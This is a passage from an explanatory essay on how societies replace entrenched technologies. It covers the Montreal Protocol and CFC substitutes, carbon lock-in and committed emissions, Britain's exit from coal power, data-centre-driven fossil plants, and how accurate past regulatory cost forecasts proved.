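In 1990 industrial countries also agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of converting factories and equipment. It had a budget of about $240 million for its first three years. The fund was a public solution to a problem that the many people affected could not organise to solve privately. However, the industrial countries refused to make chemical companies license their technology, so it was easier for developing countries to get help buying the new chemicals than making them.

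The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Without such limits, a company could have moved its CFC factory to a non-member and sold the output back to members. The treaty banned this trade and threatened to extend the ban to products made with CFCs. Each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers, and so with a stronger reason to join. This is the same mechanism as increasing returns to adoption, except that here it helped people abandon a harmful technology. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

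### Electronics makers moved faster than refrigerator makers

Electronics companies had long argued that they could not easily replace CFCs, and chemical companies agreed that CFC-113 would be the hardest to replace. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could replace it for cleaning circuit boards. Other companies used water-based cleaners or changed how they soldered so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

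Falkner points out that the solvent was not part of the finished product, so a company could change its cleaning process without redesigning what it sold. Electronics firms were also used to changing their methods often, and did not rely on chemical companies for new ideas. An environmental manager at one electronics firm recalled that "the writing was on the wall", so the firms preferred to move at their own pace. DuPont had expected these customers to wait for its substitute, and as a result it lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

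Refrigeration and air conditioning took longer to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. Their use rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. The technical problem was harder, and manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a similar replacement fluid.

A German example suggests that part of this delay was avoidable. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead. The larger German manufacturers campaigned against the idea and then adopted it. By 1996, 90% of household refrigerators sold in Germany used hydrocarbons. The United States did not widely adopt them, mainly because they are flammable and safety rules effectively kept them out. Large commercial systems in Germany and elsewhere continued to rely on the chemical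 industry's products.

### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

Some writers think that governments could agree in Montreal because industry already had substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". Economic models of treaties are consistent with this view, since they predict that countries will sign only treaties that cost them little. Benedick, by contrast, argued that the treaty pushed companies to do what they had thought impossible two years earlier.

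To test these claims, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. There were few such patents and articles before 1987, and the number was not growing. Dugoua then compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, in case research was increasing everywhere. Relative to those chemicals, patents on CFC substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty and articles by about 500%. Another method of comparison gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%.

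Companies were probably not hiding CFC substitutes before the treaty. If they had been, we would expect a rush of patents as soon as the treaty created a market. Instead, the number of patents rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

The study cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. Within six months of the signing, new evidence on chlorine emerged and DuPont decided to stop production, and both would have encouraged research. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents on substitutes that were not used in consumer products, so pressure from shoppers was probably not the main cause. The 14 chemicals also exclude hydrocarbons and water-based cleaners, so the count misses some of the most successful alternatives.

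The dates of DuPont's spending and announcements help to settle the question:

| Date | Evidence and rules | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | American limits on aerosols; EPA considers wider ones | Spends about $70 million on substitutes |
| About 1981 | Forecasts of ozone loss fall; wider limits look unlikely | Stops the research |
| 1985–1986 | Ozone hole; pressure for new limits | Revives the research; supports international limits |
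| September 1987 | Treaty requires a 50% cut | Supports the treaty |
| 1988 | Panel reports losses in the north | Spends over $30 million; announces a full phase-out |
| 1989 | Governments prepare to tighten the treaty | Spends over $45 million |

DuPont's research spending rose and fell with the prospect of regulation. The company spent an average of about $14 million a year in the late 1970s, when wider limits seemed likely. It stopped the research when the threat receded and resumed it when the threat returned, a year before the treaty. In 1988 it spent $30 million, but prices had nearly doubled over the decade, so the earlier annual spending was worth almost as much.

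Sunstein's view is partly right, because chemists had known the basic molecules since the 1930s and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. The earlier research also helped producers say in 1986 that they could develop substitutes within about five years, which made a treaty easier to negotiate. But producers still had to test the substitutes for toxicity, find affordable ways to make them and adapt equipment. Thirteen producers set up joint testing programmes only after the treaty. DuPont's commercial interest does not fully explain the outcome either, because the substitutes could not be profitable until governments restricted CFCs.

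Dugoua concludes that the treaty worked in steps. A modest but binding limit led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next limit. Falkner adds that users influenced the pace. When European aerosol companies and electronics makers switched sooner than expected, governments could see that a complete phase-out was realistic.

### The substitutes had harms of their own

The first replacements resembled CFCs because manufacturers wanted something that would work in similar equipment. The common refrigerant CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms in each molecule. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which still contains chlorine but does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. These compounds belong to two families, the HCFCs and the HFCs.

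Scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but chemical companies rushed to expand its production anyway. DuPont argued that a strict limit on HCFCs would delay the end of CFCs, since users would have nothing to switch to. This was a reasonable argument for using HCFCs temporarily, but DuPont hoped they would meet as much as 40% of the demand for CFCs. In 1990 the US Congress limited HCFCs and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22. Refrigerator makers that had chosen HCFC-22 then had to switch again, often to HFCs.

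HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to amend it to phase down HFCs. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified this amendment. It should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The hydrocarbon refrigerators of 1992 had already avoided both problems, so HFCs were not the only possible replacement for CFCs, at least in homes.

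### Illegal production and the slow recovery of ozone

By 2022 countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol bans, according to UNEP (2022). But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production for years. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners had already found Chinese foam makers using illegal CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

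The episode shows that a phase-out can partly reverse if the old product stays cheaper and governments stop checking. It also shows that a ban on CFCs is easier to monitor than bans on many other harmful products, because anyone with the right instruments can detect secret production while in another country.

Legal emissions also remain a problem. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks of the exempt raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

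The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of measurements, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak level, reached around 2000.

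Ozone-depleting chemicals in the air high above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic, and about two decades after that over Antarctica.

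## How long-lived plants and networks keep fossil fuels in use

The Montreal Protocol let people keep a refrigerator that used CFCs until it wore out. The same approach would take much longer with fossil fuels, because a coal power plant typically runs for about 45 years and some buildings stand for more than a century. Power plants, pipelines, roads and buildings also have to be compatible with one another, and many laws, professions and habits have grown up around them.

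### What scientists and oil companies knew

In 1965 scientists warned the US president about carbon dioxide (CO₂) in an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by his Science Advisory Committee. They predicted that burning fossil fuels would raise the amount of CO₂ in the air by about 25% by 2000, and that this might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes them as saying that CO₂ would "almost certainly cause significant changes", but they were referring to the stratosphere. Their conclusions called for more measurements and for research on offsetting the warming, perhaps by spreading reflective particles over the oceans, but did not mention burning less fuel.

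Fourteen years later, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues reviewed the available climate models for the US National Academy of Sciences in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. They estimated that doubling the CO₂ in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They warned that the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, so people might notice little until a large change was already unavoidable. The foreword concluded that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

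The oil company Exxon, whose predecessor had helped to found Ethyl, was studying the problem too. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 temperature projections that its scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with outside researchers. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate against later measurements, depending on the method of comparison. The projected warming averaged 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent scientists' projections. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000.

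The company publicly emphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but others can check their comparison against the documents and temperature records.

The projections are strong evidence that Exxon knew about the harm and obscured it, but they do not show how quickly its customers could have stopped buying its products.

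### How technologies and institutions grew together

*Carbon lock-in* is the tendency of fossil-fuel systems to persist because their equipment, rules and habits reinforce one another. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) used the idea to explain why governments had done so little about climate change.

The car is one of Unruh's main examples. In 1885 people thought the gasoline engine was less promising than steam or electric power, because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But gasoline was very cheap, since refiners produced it as an unwanted by-product of kerosene. As gasoline cars spread, technical schools began training mechanics and universities set up departments of highway engineering. Dozens of groups, including the National Paving Brick Association, lobbied for new roads. Better roads encouraged more driving, drivers paid fuel taxes, and governments used the money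 to build more roads.

The electricity system grew in a similar way. When regulators approved a new power plant, the larger system could supply cheaper and more reliable power. People then found new uses for electricity, and regulators approved more plants to meet the demand. Regulators preferred proven technology because they could lose their jobs over a blackout.

Unruh described these effects in a narrative and did not try to measure their strength. The evidence Unruh gave that people had passed up better alternatives was mainly about ways to save energy. For example, a British government study in 1980 found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of economic output by 20%. Ten years later, after people had made those savings, another study found a further 20%. Some economists replied that such savings must have hidden costs, or people would already have made them.

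Unruh thought lock-in delayed replacement but was not permanent. Unruh (2002) later argued that escaping it would probably require pressure from outside the system.

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) divides carbon lock-in into three types. One of these, *infrastructural* lock-in, comes from long-lasting equipment and structures. A well-designed building needs almost no heating even in a cold climate, while a poorly insulated one needs a lot every winter until somebody renovates it. Buildings typically last 20 to 30 years in China and more than 100 in Australia, so a builder's decision can affect fuel use long after the first boiler wears out.

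*Institutional* lock-in comes from laws and official rules, and it is often deliberate. Companies that profit from a rule can spend some of that profit on lobbying to keep it. The same process can help cleaner technologies. After Germany passed a law that encouraged investment in renewable energy, the companies that grew under it lobbied to defend it. When the older power companies failed to overturn the law, investors became more confident and renewable energy grew faster.

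*Behavioural* lock-in comes from habits and social expectations. Someone who drives to work every morning may stop considering the bus. In one experiment, researchers gave drivers a free bus pass for a month. A month after it expired, they were still taking the bus more often than before, which suggests that habit had helped keep them driving. But such results may not last, and the wider evidence is weak. Of 77 studies of attempts to change how people travel, fewer than a fifth had strong methods, and only half of those found a fall in car use.

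### Committed emissions

*Committed emissions* are the CO₂ that existing equipment will release if it runs as usual until the end of its life. For a power plant:

committed emissions = capacity × hours run per year × emissions per unit of electricity × years left

Suppose a coal plant has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and runs 55% of the time, or 4,818 hours a year. It then generates about 4.8 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. If each MWh releases 0.9 tonnes of CO₂, the plant emits about 4.3 million tonnes a year, or about 130 million tonnes over 30 years.

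Estimates of committed emissions depend heavily on how long plants are assumed to last. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years, but only 98 billion if each ran for 20. Halving the lifetime cuts the total by more than half because many plants are already partway through their lives. A 15-year-old plant has 25 years left if it lasts 40 years, but only five if it lasts 20. Committed emissions are not a forecast, because owners can close plants early or keep them open longer than usual.

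In 2010 Steven Davis and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, vehicles, factories and buildings would emit 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly half of it from power plants. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated 658 billion tonnes from equipment that existed in 2018. Power plants that companies were planning or building would add another 188 billion.

The *carbon budget* is the amount of CO₂ that people can still emit while having a given chance of keeping warming below a given level. When Tong and colleagues published their estimate, the budget for 1.5°C was about 420 to 580 billion tonnes, which is less than existing equipment alone would emit.

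The budget has since shrunk. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), published in Earth System Science Data, estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and will pass 1.5°C in about four years. It estimates the remaining budget at the start of 2026 at 130 billion tonnes, or about three years of current emissions. That equals the committed emissions of 1,000 plants like the one in the example, and the world's coal plants have about twice the capacity of those 1,000 plants. The exact figure is uncertain, since the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated in November 2025 that 170 billion tonnes remained.

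Some of the emissions that Tong and colleagues counted have already happened. From 2019 to 2025, fossil fuels released at most about 38 billion tonnes a year, for a total of 266 billion. Even if all of that came from equipment in their count, and nobody had built anything since, about 390 billion tonnes would remain. That is three times the IGCC budget and more than twice the larger one. To stay within either budget, owners would have to close a lot of equipment early, run it less or capture its CO₂.

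### What it would take to close equipment early

How hard it is to avoid committed emissions depends partly on what it costs to replace the equipment. Erickson (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, compared different kinds of equipment using four measures:

- how long the equipment lasts
- how much CO₂ new purchases would add, compared with a path that limits warming to 2°C
- what carbon price would make owners replace working equipment
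- how much political and social support the technology is likely to have, judged roughly by its market share.

Suppose an existing coal plant costs $30 per MWh to run, while power from a new wind farm costs $57 per MWh, including construction. The owner keeps the coal plant because running it costs less than building and running the wind farm. If the plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a carbon price of $30 a tonne would close the $27 gap ($27 ÷ 0.9 = $30).

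These are Erickson's estimates for the three most important kinds of equipment. The middle column covers purchases between 2015 and 2030:

| Equipment | Extra lifetime emissions compared with the 2°C path | Carbon price needed for early replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 200 billion tonnes | about $30 a tonne |
| Gas power plants | 25 billion tonnes | about $20 a tonne |
| Gasoline and diesel passenger cars | 14 billion tonnes | more than $1,000 a tonne |

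Coal plants are among the greatest risks because they last so long and emit so much, even though the carbon price needed to replace them is fairly low. Cars have much shorter lives, but scrapping one early is an expensive way to avoid CO₂. Suppose an old car costs $1,000 and emits 2 tonnes of CO₂ a year to run, while a new electric car would cost $3,000 a year, including its purchase price. The driver would pay an extra $2,000 a year to avoid 2 tonnes, or $1,000 a tonne. Choosing the electric car when the old one wears out is much cheaper.

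The ranking depends on forecasts that are now partly out of date. Erickson's high-carbon scenario had coal supplying 44% of the world's electricity in 2030. By 2024 coal's share was already down to about 35%, so the figure of 200 billion tonnes is probably too high.

A *stranded asset* is equipment that loses its value before the end of its working life. Suppose a plant cost $2 billion to build and earns $150 million a year more than it costs to run, for 40 years. Ignoring interest, it has earned back $1.5 billion after ten years. If a new law forces it to close then, the owner loses the remaining $500 million of the investment and $4 billion of expected profit. If it closes after 30 years instead, the owner has recovered the investment and loses only $1.5 billion of expected profit.

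The owner could lose billions and so has a strong reason to oppose the law. Owners of pipelines, refineries and filling stations have a similar reason. Their equipment burns little fuel itself, but it has few other uses.

### Coal's end in British power generation

Britain's last coal power plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Coal had supplied about 40% of the country's electricity as recently as 2012.

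Several policies helped Britain burn less coal. European air pollution rules led owners to close some old plants because cleaning up their exhaust would have cost too much. From April 2015, power companies also paid a British tax of about £18 per tonne of CO₂, on top of the European carbon price. Coal plants emit about 0.9 tonnes per MWh, so the tax added about £16 to the cost of each MWh they produced. Gas plants emit less than half as much, so it added only about £7 per MWh to their costs. Gas was also becoming cheaper. Coal's share of electricity fell from about 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016.

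The two carbon charges together came to about $35 a tonne, close to the price at which Erickson had estimated owners would replace coal plants. But that estimate assumed owners would have to build the replacements. Britain already had gas plants that could run for more hours, which made the first large cuts easier. Wind power and lower demand for electricity also helped.

Most British coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and Ratcliffe was more than 55 years old when it closed, so closing them stranded much less investment than closing ten-year-old plants in Asia would. Coal also had fewer people left to defend it, since Britain had been closing mines for decades and its last deep coal mine shut in December 2015.

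Seto and colleagues point out that a cleaner power plant supplies the same product as a dirty one, which gives its owner little reason to upgrade. But this also made coal easier to abandon, because electricity users didn't have to replace their lamps or washing machines. Gasoline is harder to give up because a driver needs a new car and somewhere to charge it.

Britain's experience is therefore good evidence that a country can stop using coal for electricity within about 12 years if its coal plants are old and it has other ways to generate power. It is much weaker evidence about fossil fuels in general, because Britain still used gas for nearly a third of its electricity in 2024.

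### Lock-in or the lack of a cheap substitute?

A coal plant may stay open because its owner has already paid for it, or because nobody has anything better to build. One way to tell these apart is to ask what a company with no plant would choose. Suppose a new coal plant costs $60 per MWh in total, of which $30 is the cost of running it. The table shows what happens as wind power becomes cheaper:

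| Cost of new wind power per MWh | Carbon price at which a new buyer chooses wind | Carbon price at which an owner closes a working coal plant |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $44 a tonne | $78 a tonne |
| $57 | none needed | $30 a tonne |
| $25 | none needed | none needed |

If wind power costs $100, even a new buyer chooses coal, so the main problem is the lack of a cheap substitute. At $57, new buyers choose wind but owners keep their existing coal plants, which is lock-in. At $25, owners save money by closing their coal plants.

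The first case leaves out the harm from CO₂ emissions. If each tonne did $50 of harm, a MWh from a new coal plant would cost society $105, so wind would be better for society even at $100, though not for the buyer. The example also leaves out the cost of supplying power when the wind drops, which can be large.

For a long time, solar and wind power were in the first row, but they have since become much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. The price of battery packs fell by a similar proportion, from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to about $115 in 2024. Cheap batteries make electric cars affordable and let power companies store solar power for the evening.

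But nuclear power was another possible substitute for coal. France invested heavily in it in response to the oil crises of the 1970s, not to protect the climate, and the nuclear share of its electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Britain's rose only from 12% to 19%. France's experience suggests that other rich countries could have used much less coal by the 1990s if they had been willing to pay for nuclear plants, which are expensive and need a lot of government support. Drivers had no comparable alternative to oil until batteries improved.

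The price of a substitute also depends on earlier decisions. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and Germany's law helped create demand when panels were still expensive. If other governments had supported solar power sooner, it would probably have become cheap sooner, though nobody can say by how many years. In that sense, the lack of a cheap substitute was partly a result of lock-in, since money and research had kept going to fossil fuels.

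Expensive substitutes, harm that polluters didn't pay for, and the industry's obstruction probably explain most of the delay in replacing fossil fuels before about 2010. Since then, old equipment has become a larger part of the problem. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Yet it projects that CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels will fall by only 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, because most existing equipment is still running.

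Even that small fall may not last. Emissions from oil are likely to drop by 1.9%, mainly because a conflict involving Iran has disrupted the energy market. This is the kind of outside pressure Unruh thought necessary, but people can go back to the same cars when oil becomes cheaper. France's response to the earlier oil crises lasted because it built different power plants.

### Power plants for data centres

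AI companies are building large data centres that need electricity day and night. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, named these centres as one cause of the 1.1% rise in fossil-fuel emissions in 2025 (Milton, *Global Carbon Budget suggests limiting warming to 1.5C is now 'beyond reach'*). Their effect on global emissions is still modest. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do not run AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

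In July 2025, regulators in Georgia let the state's main power company keep running coal units that it had planned to close by the end of 2028. The company expected data centres to account for most of its growth in demand.

The US government has also intervened to keep coal plants open. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before it was due to close, and later orders kept it available into 2026. The department cited a risk of power shortages in the region. It expects electricity demand to grow partly because of data centres, but the order did not depend on any particular one, so it is weaker evidence of their effect than the decision in Georgia.

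Other plants are new, such as the three gas plants that regulators in Louisiana approved in August 2025, mainly to supply a data centre for Meta, the owner of Facebook. Their total capacity is about 2,260 MW. If they run 60% of the time and emit 0.35 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, they will release about 4.2 million tonnes a year, or 125 million over 30 years. That is nearly as much as the coal plant in the earlier example, which has less than half the capacity.

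Meta's contract with the power company, Entergy, lasts only 15 years, so about half of these emissions would come after it ends. If Meta did not renew it, Entergy could run the plants less often, which Erickson suggests might happen to gas plants in a cleaner power system. But Entergy would have reason to keep using the existing plants whenever they could supply power more cheaply than a new source. Entergy's other customers might also have to pay any construction costs that Meta had not covered.

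## Claims that there was no alternative, checked against what happened

Companies supply much of the evidence about how hard their products would be to replace, and they often gain when a rule is delayed. Researchers can check such claims by comparing the forecast cost of a rule with the cost measured afterwards. If the forecast was far too high, users probably depended on the old technology less than they seemed to.

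### Forecast and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared the forecast cost with the actual cost for 28 rules, most of them American rules on pollution or safety at work. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. The government agencies that wrote the rules also made the forecasts, so even officials who wanted a rule tended to overstate its cost.

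Many rules cost less in total than forecast because they achieved less than planned, so a low total does not show that a rule was good value. For EPA and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution were too low about as often as they were too high.

The examples below come from an earlier draft, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), and from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by a research office of the US Congress:

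| OSHA rule | Forecast cost | Cost found afterwards | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes from coke ovens, 1976 (three steel companies) | $91 million | $5–7 million | Companies did not fully comply |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills modernised to compete with imports |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Slightly more | Hospitals cut exposure further than the rule required |
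| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Foundries switched to resins containing less of it |

Agencies usually have to name an existing method of compliance and may have to defend it in court, so they leave out future inventions and lean towards high cost estimates. They also get much of their data from the firms they regulate. These firms may exaggerate on purpose, or just quote the price of standard equipment because looking for a cheaper method isn't worth the effort until the rule is final. Firms complain loudly when a forecast is too low, but nobody has much reason to correct one that is too high.

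There is less evidence on industry's own forecasts, but they seem to be less accurate. In 1994 California's air regulator expected low-emission technology to add $114 to the price of each car, while an industry estimate was $788. The regulator's survey in 1998 found an actual cost of $83. The regulator was checking its own forecast, but the true cost would have to be more than nine times what it found for the industry's estimate to be right.

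Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) gives more examples of companies overestimating costs, and Goodstein and Hodges made the same argument in The American Prospect in 1997. Such collections cannot show how common the error is, because their compilers chose the cases. The 28 rules are not a random sample either. To be included, each rule needed a detailed later study, and economists especially like to study rules that use tradable permits or charges, where forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high. EPA also paid for part of the work, and Morgenstern was on leave from the agency.

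Later reviews have not settled the matter. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major EPA rules. Most of the studies covered how firms complied, but only some covered unit costs. The Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, cites reviews in which agencies overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated those of 6. Ackerman, an economist at Tufts University, discusses the White House budget office's claim that agencies underestimate costs more often than they overestimate them.

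### The American limit on vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 Goodrich, the largest American PVC producer, reported that three workers from one plant had died of a liver cancer so rare that only 20 to 30 Americans a year got it. At the time, factories could expose workers to up to 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas. OSHA lowered the limit to 50 ppm in April and soon proposed allowing no detectable gas, which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

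The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had already said that a limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects failed predictions by opponents of regulation. Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, reported from the hearings that an executive at Tenneco, a large producer, called the proposal "unrealistic and impossible".

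The industry also commissioned a study from the consultants Arthur D. Little, which warned that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. But *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article from August 1974, reports that the consultants modelled an immediate shutdown of every PVC resin plant, with almost no time for customers to find other materials. The study therefore estimated how much the economy depended on PVC, which may well have been a lot, rather than the cost of making PVC with less gas in the air.

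The petrochemical industry used similar reasoning to defend leaded gasoline. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* quotes a statement that removing lead threatened the jobs of 14 million Americans who depended directly on the petrochemical industry and 29 million who depended on it indirectly. Together, they would have been about half of all American workers in the early 1970s, and few of their jobs had anything to do with lead.

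OSHA's own consultants also doubted that plants could reach 1 ppm. In one report, the firm Foster D. Snell predicted that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 cents a pound to 7.69 cents if plants got down to 2–5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents if they had to eliminate all detectable gas.

OSHA set the exposure limit for vinyl chloride at 1 ppm in October 1974. It conceded that plants would not soon meet the limit for every job, and required respirators where other controls fell short. The manufacturers sued and lost. In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit noted that Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. The court thought the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities".

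The main producers complied with the rule within 18 months. Much of the exposure came from gas left in the PVC resin, at concentrations of 10,000 to 30,000 ppm at some stages of production, according to *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Stripping of PVC Resins*, by the Goodrich engineer Krause. Within a year of the rule, a new "stripping" process that removed this gas was on the market, and it also improved production. Stopping leaks saved money too. Tenneco's executive had said the industry was losing 5% of its product, and at 7.41 cents a pound, 5% of national output was worth about $19 million a year.

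The most credible forecast had put the total cost at about $1 billion, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that companies spent $228–278 million. Other estimates in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Past Decisions*, a critique of cost-benefit analysis, put the actual cost at 7% or 10% of the forecast. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but only modestly.

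### The cost of ending CFC use

Some forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs were too high and others were too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared them with the prices that American users later paid. When a government limits CFC sales, the price rises until users cut back enough to meet the limit. If the price rises by $5 a kilogram, for example, users will make any cut that costs them less than $5 a kilogram, so the price increase measures the cost of the last and most expensive cuts.

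In May 1986, before the Montreal Protocol, the research organisation RAND greatly overestimated this cost for CFC-11 and CFC-12, partly because it did not expect HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in cooling. Nobody could yet make HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it. RAND slightly underestimated the cost for the solvent CFC-113, even though electronics companies gave it up quickly.

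EPA's August 1988 cost forecast appears to have been too low. Harrington and colleagues explain that governments later made the deadlines earlier, so users had to make cuts before cheaper methods were ready. They still counted CFCs as an overestimate because they used the 1986 forecast, which they judged had more influence on the American decision to sign the treaty. CFCs would not have counted as an overestimate if they had used the 1988 forecast.

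The producers forecast only the price of substitutes, while critics of the phase-out tried to estimate the cost of the whole change. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, before production ended, put the cost to American refrigeration and air conditioning at $44.5–99.4 billion over a decade. More than ten years after the treaty, Lieberman still called the costs substantial in *Doomsday Déjà vu*.

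Hammitt's results cannot confirm or refute this total, because they concern the cost of the last kilogram. Even if the total was right, it came to roughly $17 to $38 a year for each American. Whether that was worth paying depends on the harm it prevented, but the expense is not evidence that people had no alternative.

### When the costs were higher than expected

Some users did depend on the old product. In 1988 EPA estimated that a complete ban on aldicarb, an insecticide, would cost $135 million. The agency correctly predicted what potato farmers would use instead, but overestimated how well those products worked. A plant virus spread, and the lost potatoes alone may have cost more than $100 million. EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

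People who favour a substitute can be as wrong as those who oppose it. In 1967 two RAND economists argued against building dams in the Grand Canyon, saying nuclear power would be cheaper. They expected a nuclear plant to cost $665 per kilowatt of capacity in 2003 dollars. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that American plants completed from 1983 onwards cost an average of $4,586 per kilowatt, almost seven times as much.

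A substitute can also do harm that nobody included in the forecast. American refiners began adding the compound MTBE to gasoline in 1979 to replace some of the octane that lead had provided. They used much more of it in the 1990s, when federal rules required cleaner-burning gasoline in cities with bad smog. EPA predicted that this gasoline would cost 2.3 cents a gallon more to make. In June 1998 the price difference was 2.3 cents in New York, 2.0 in California and 1.8 in Texas, so Harrington and colleagues rated the unit cost forecast as accurate.

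But MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so it spread through groundwater when fuel tanks leaked. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half of its drinking water. The price of gasoline did not include that damage. California banned MTBE starting in 2004, and its refiners switched to ethanol, which GM had tested in the 1920s. The contamination is a reason to test substitutes and watch for leaks, but a poor argument for having kept lead, since refiners had other ways to raise octane.

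A low total for spending on compliance can also leave out heavy losses for small firms. In 1978 OSHA set a strict limit on lead in the air at smelters that recycle old batteries. It later estimated that they would need $150 million of new equipment, in 1992 dollars, but by early 1994 they had spent at most $20 million. Many small smelters had closed under pressure from low lead prices and the combined cost of OSHA's and EPA's rules. A smelter that closes buys no new equipment, so the total is lower even though its owner and workers have lost their livelihoods.

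The lead limit also gives some support to companies' claims that a rule is impossible to meet. The new smelting methods OSHA was counting on never became established, and the one American smelter that used the most promising of them went bankrupt. Sixteen years after the rule, most plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times as high as the new one. Workers' blood lead levels did fall, partly because of respirators and better hygiene. OSHA's enforcement was weak, so it is hard to tell how much more the smelters could have done.

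### What would have happened without the rule?

To work out what a rule cost, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose a textile mill spends $10 million on modern machines that also meet the dust limit. Its accounts would look the same whether or not it would have bought the machines without the rule. If it would have bought them that year anyway to compete with imports, the rule cost it nothing, but didn't cause the cleaner air either. If it would never have bought them, the rule cost it up to $10 million, less whatever the machines saved.

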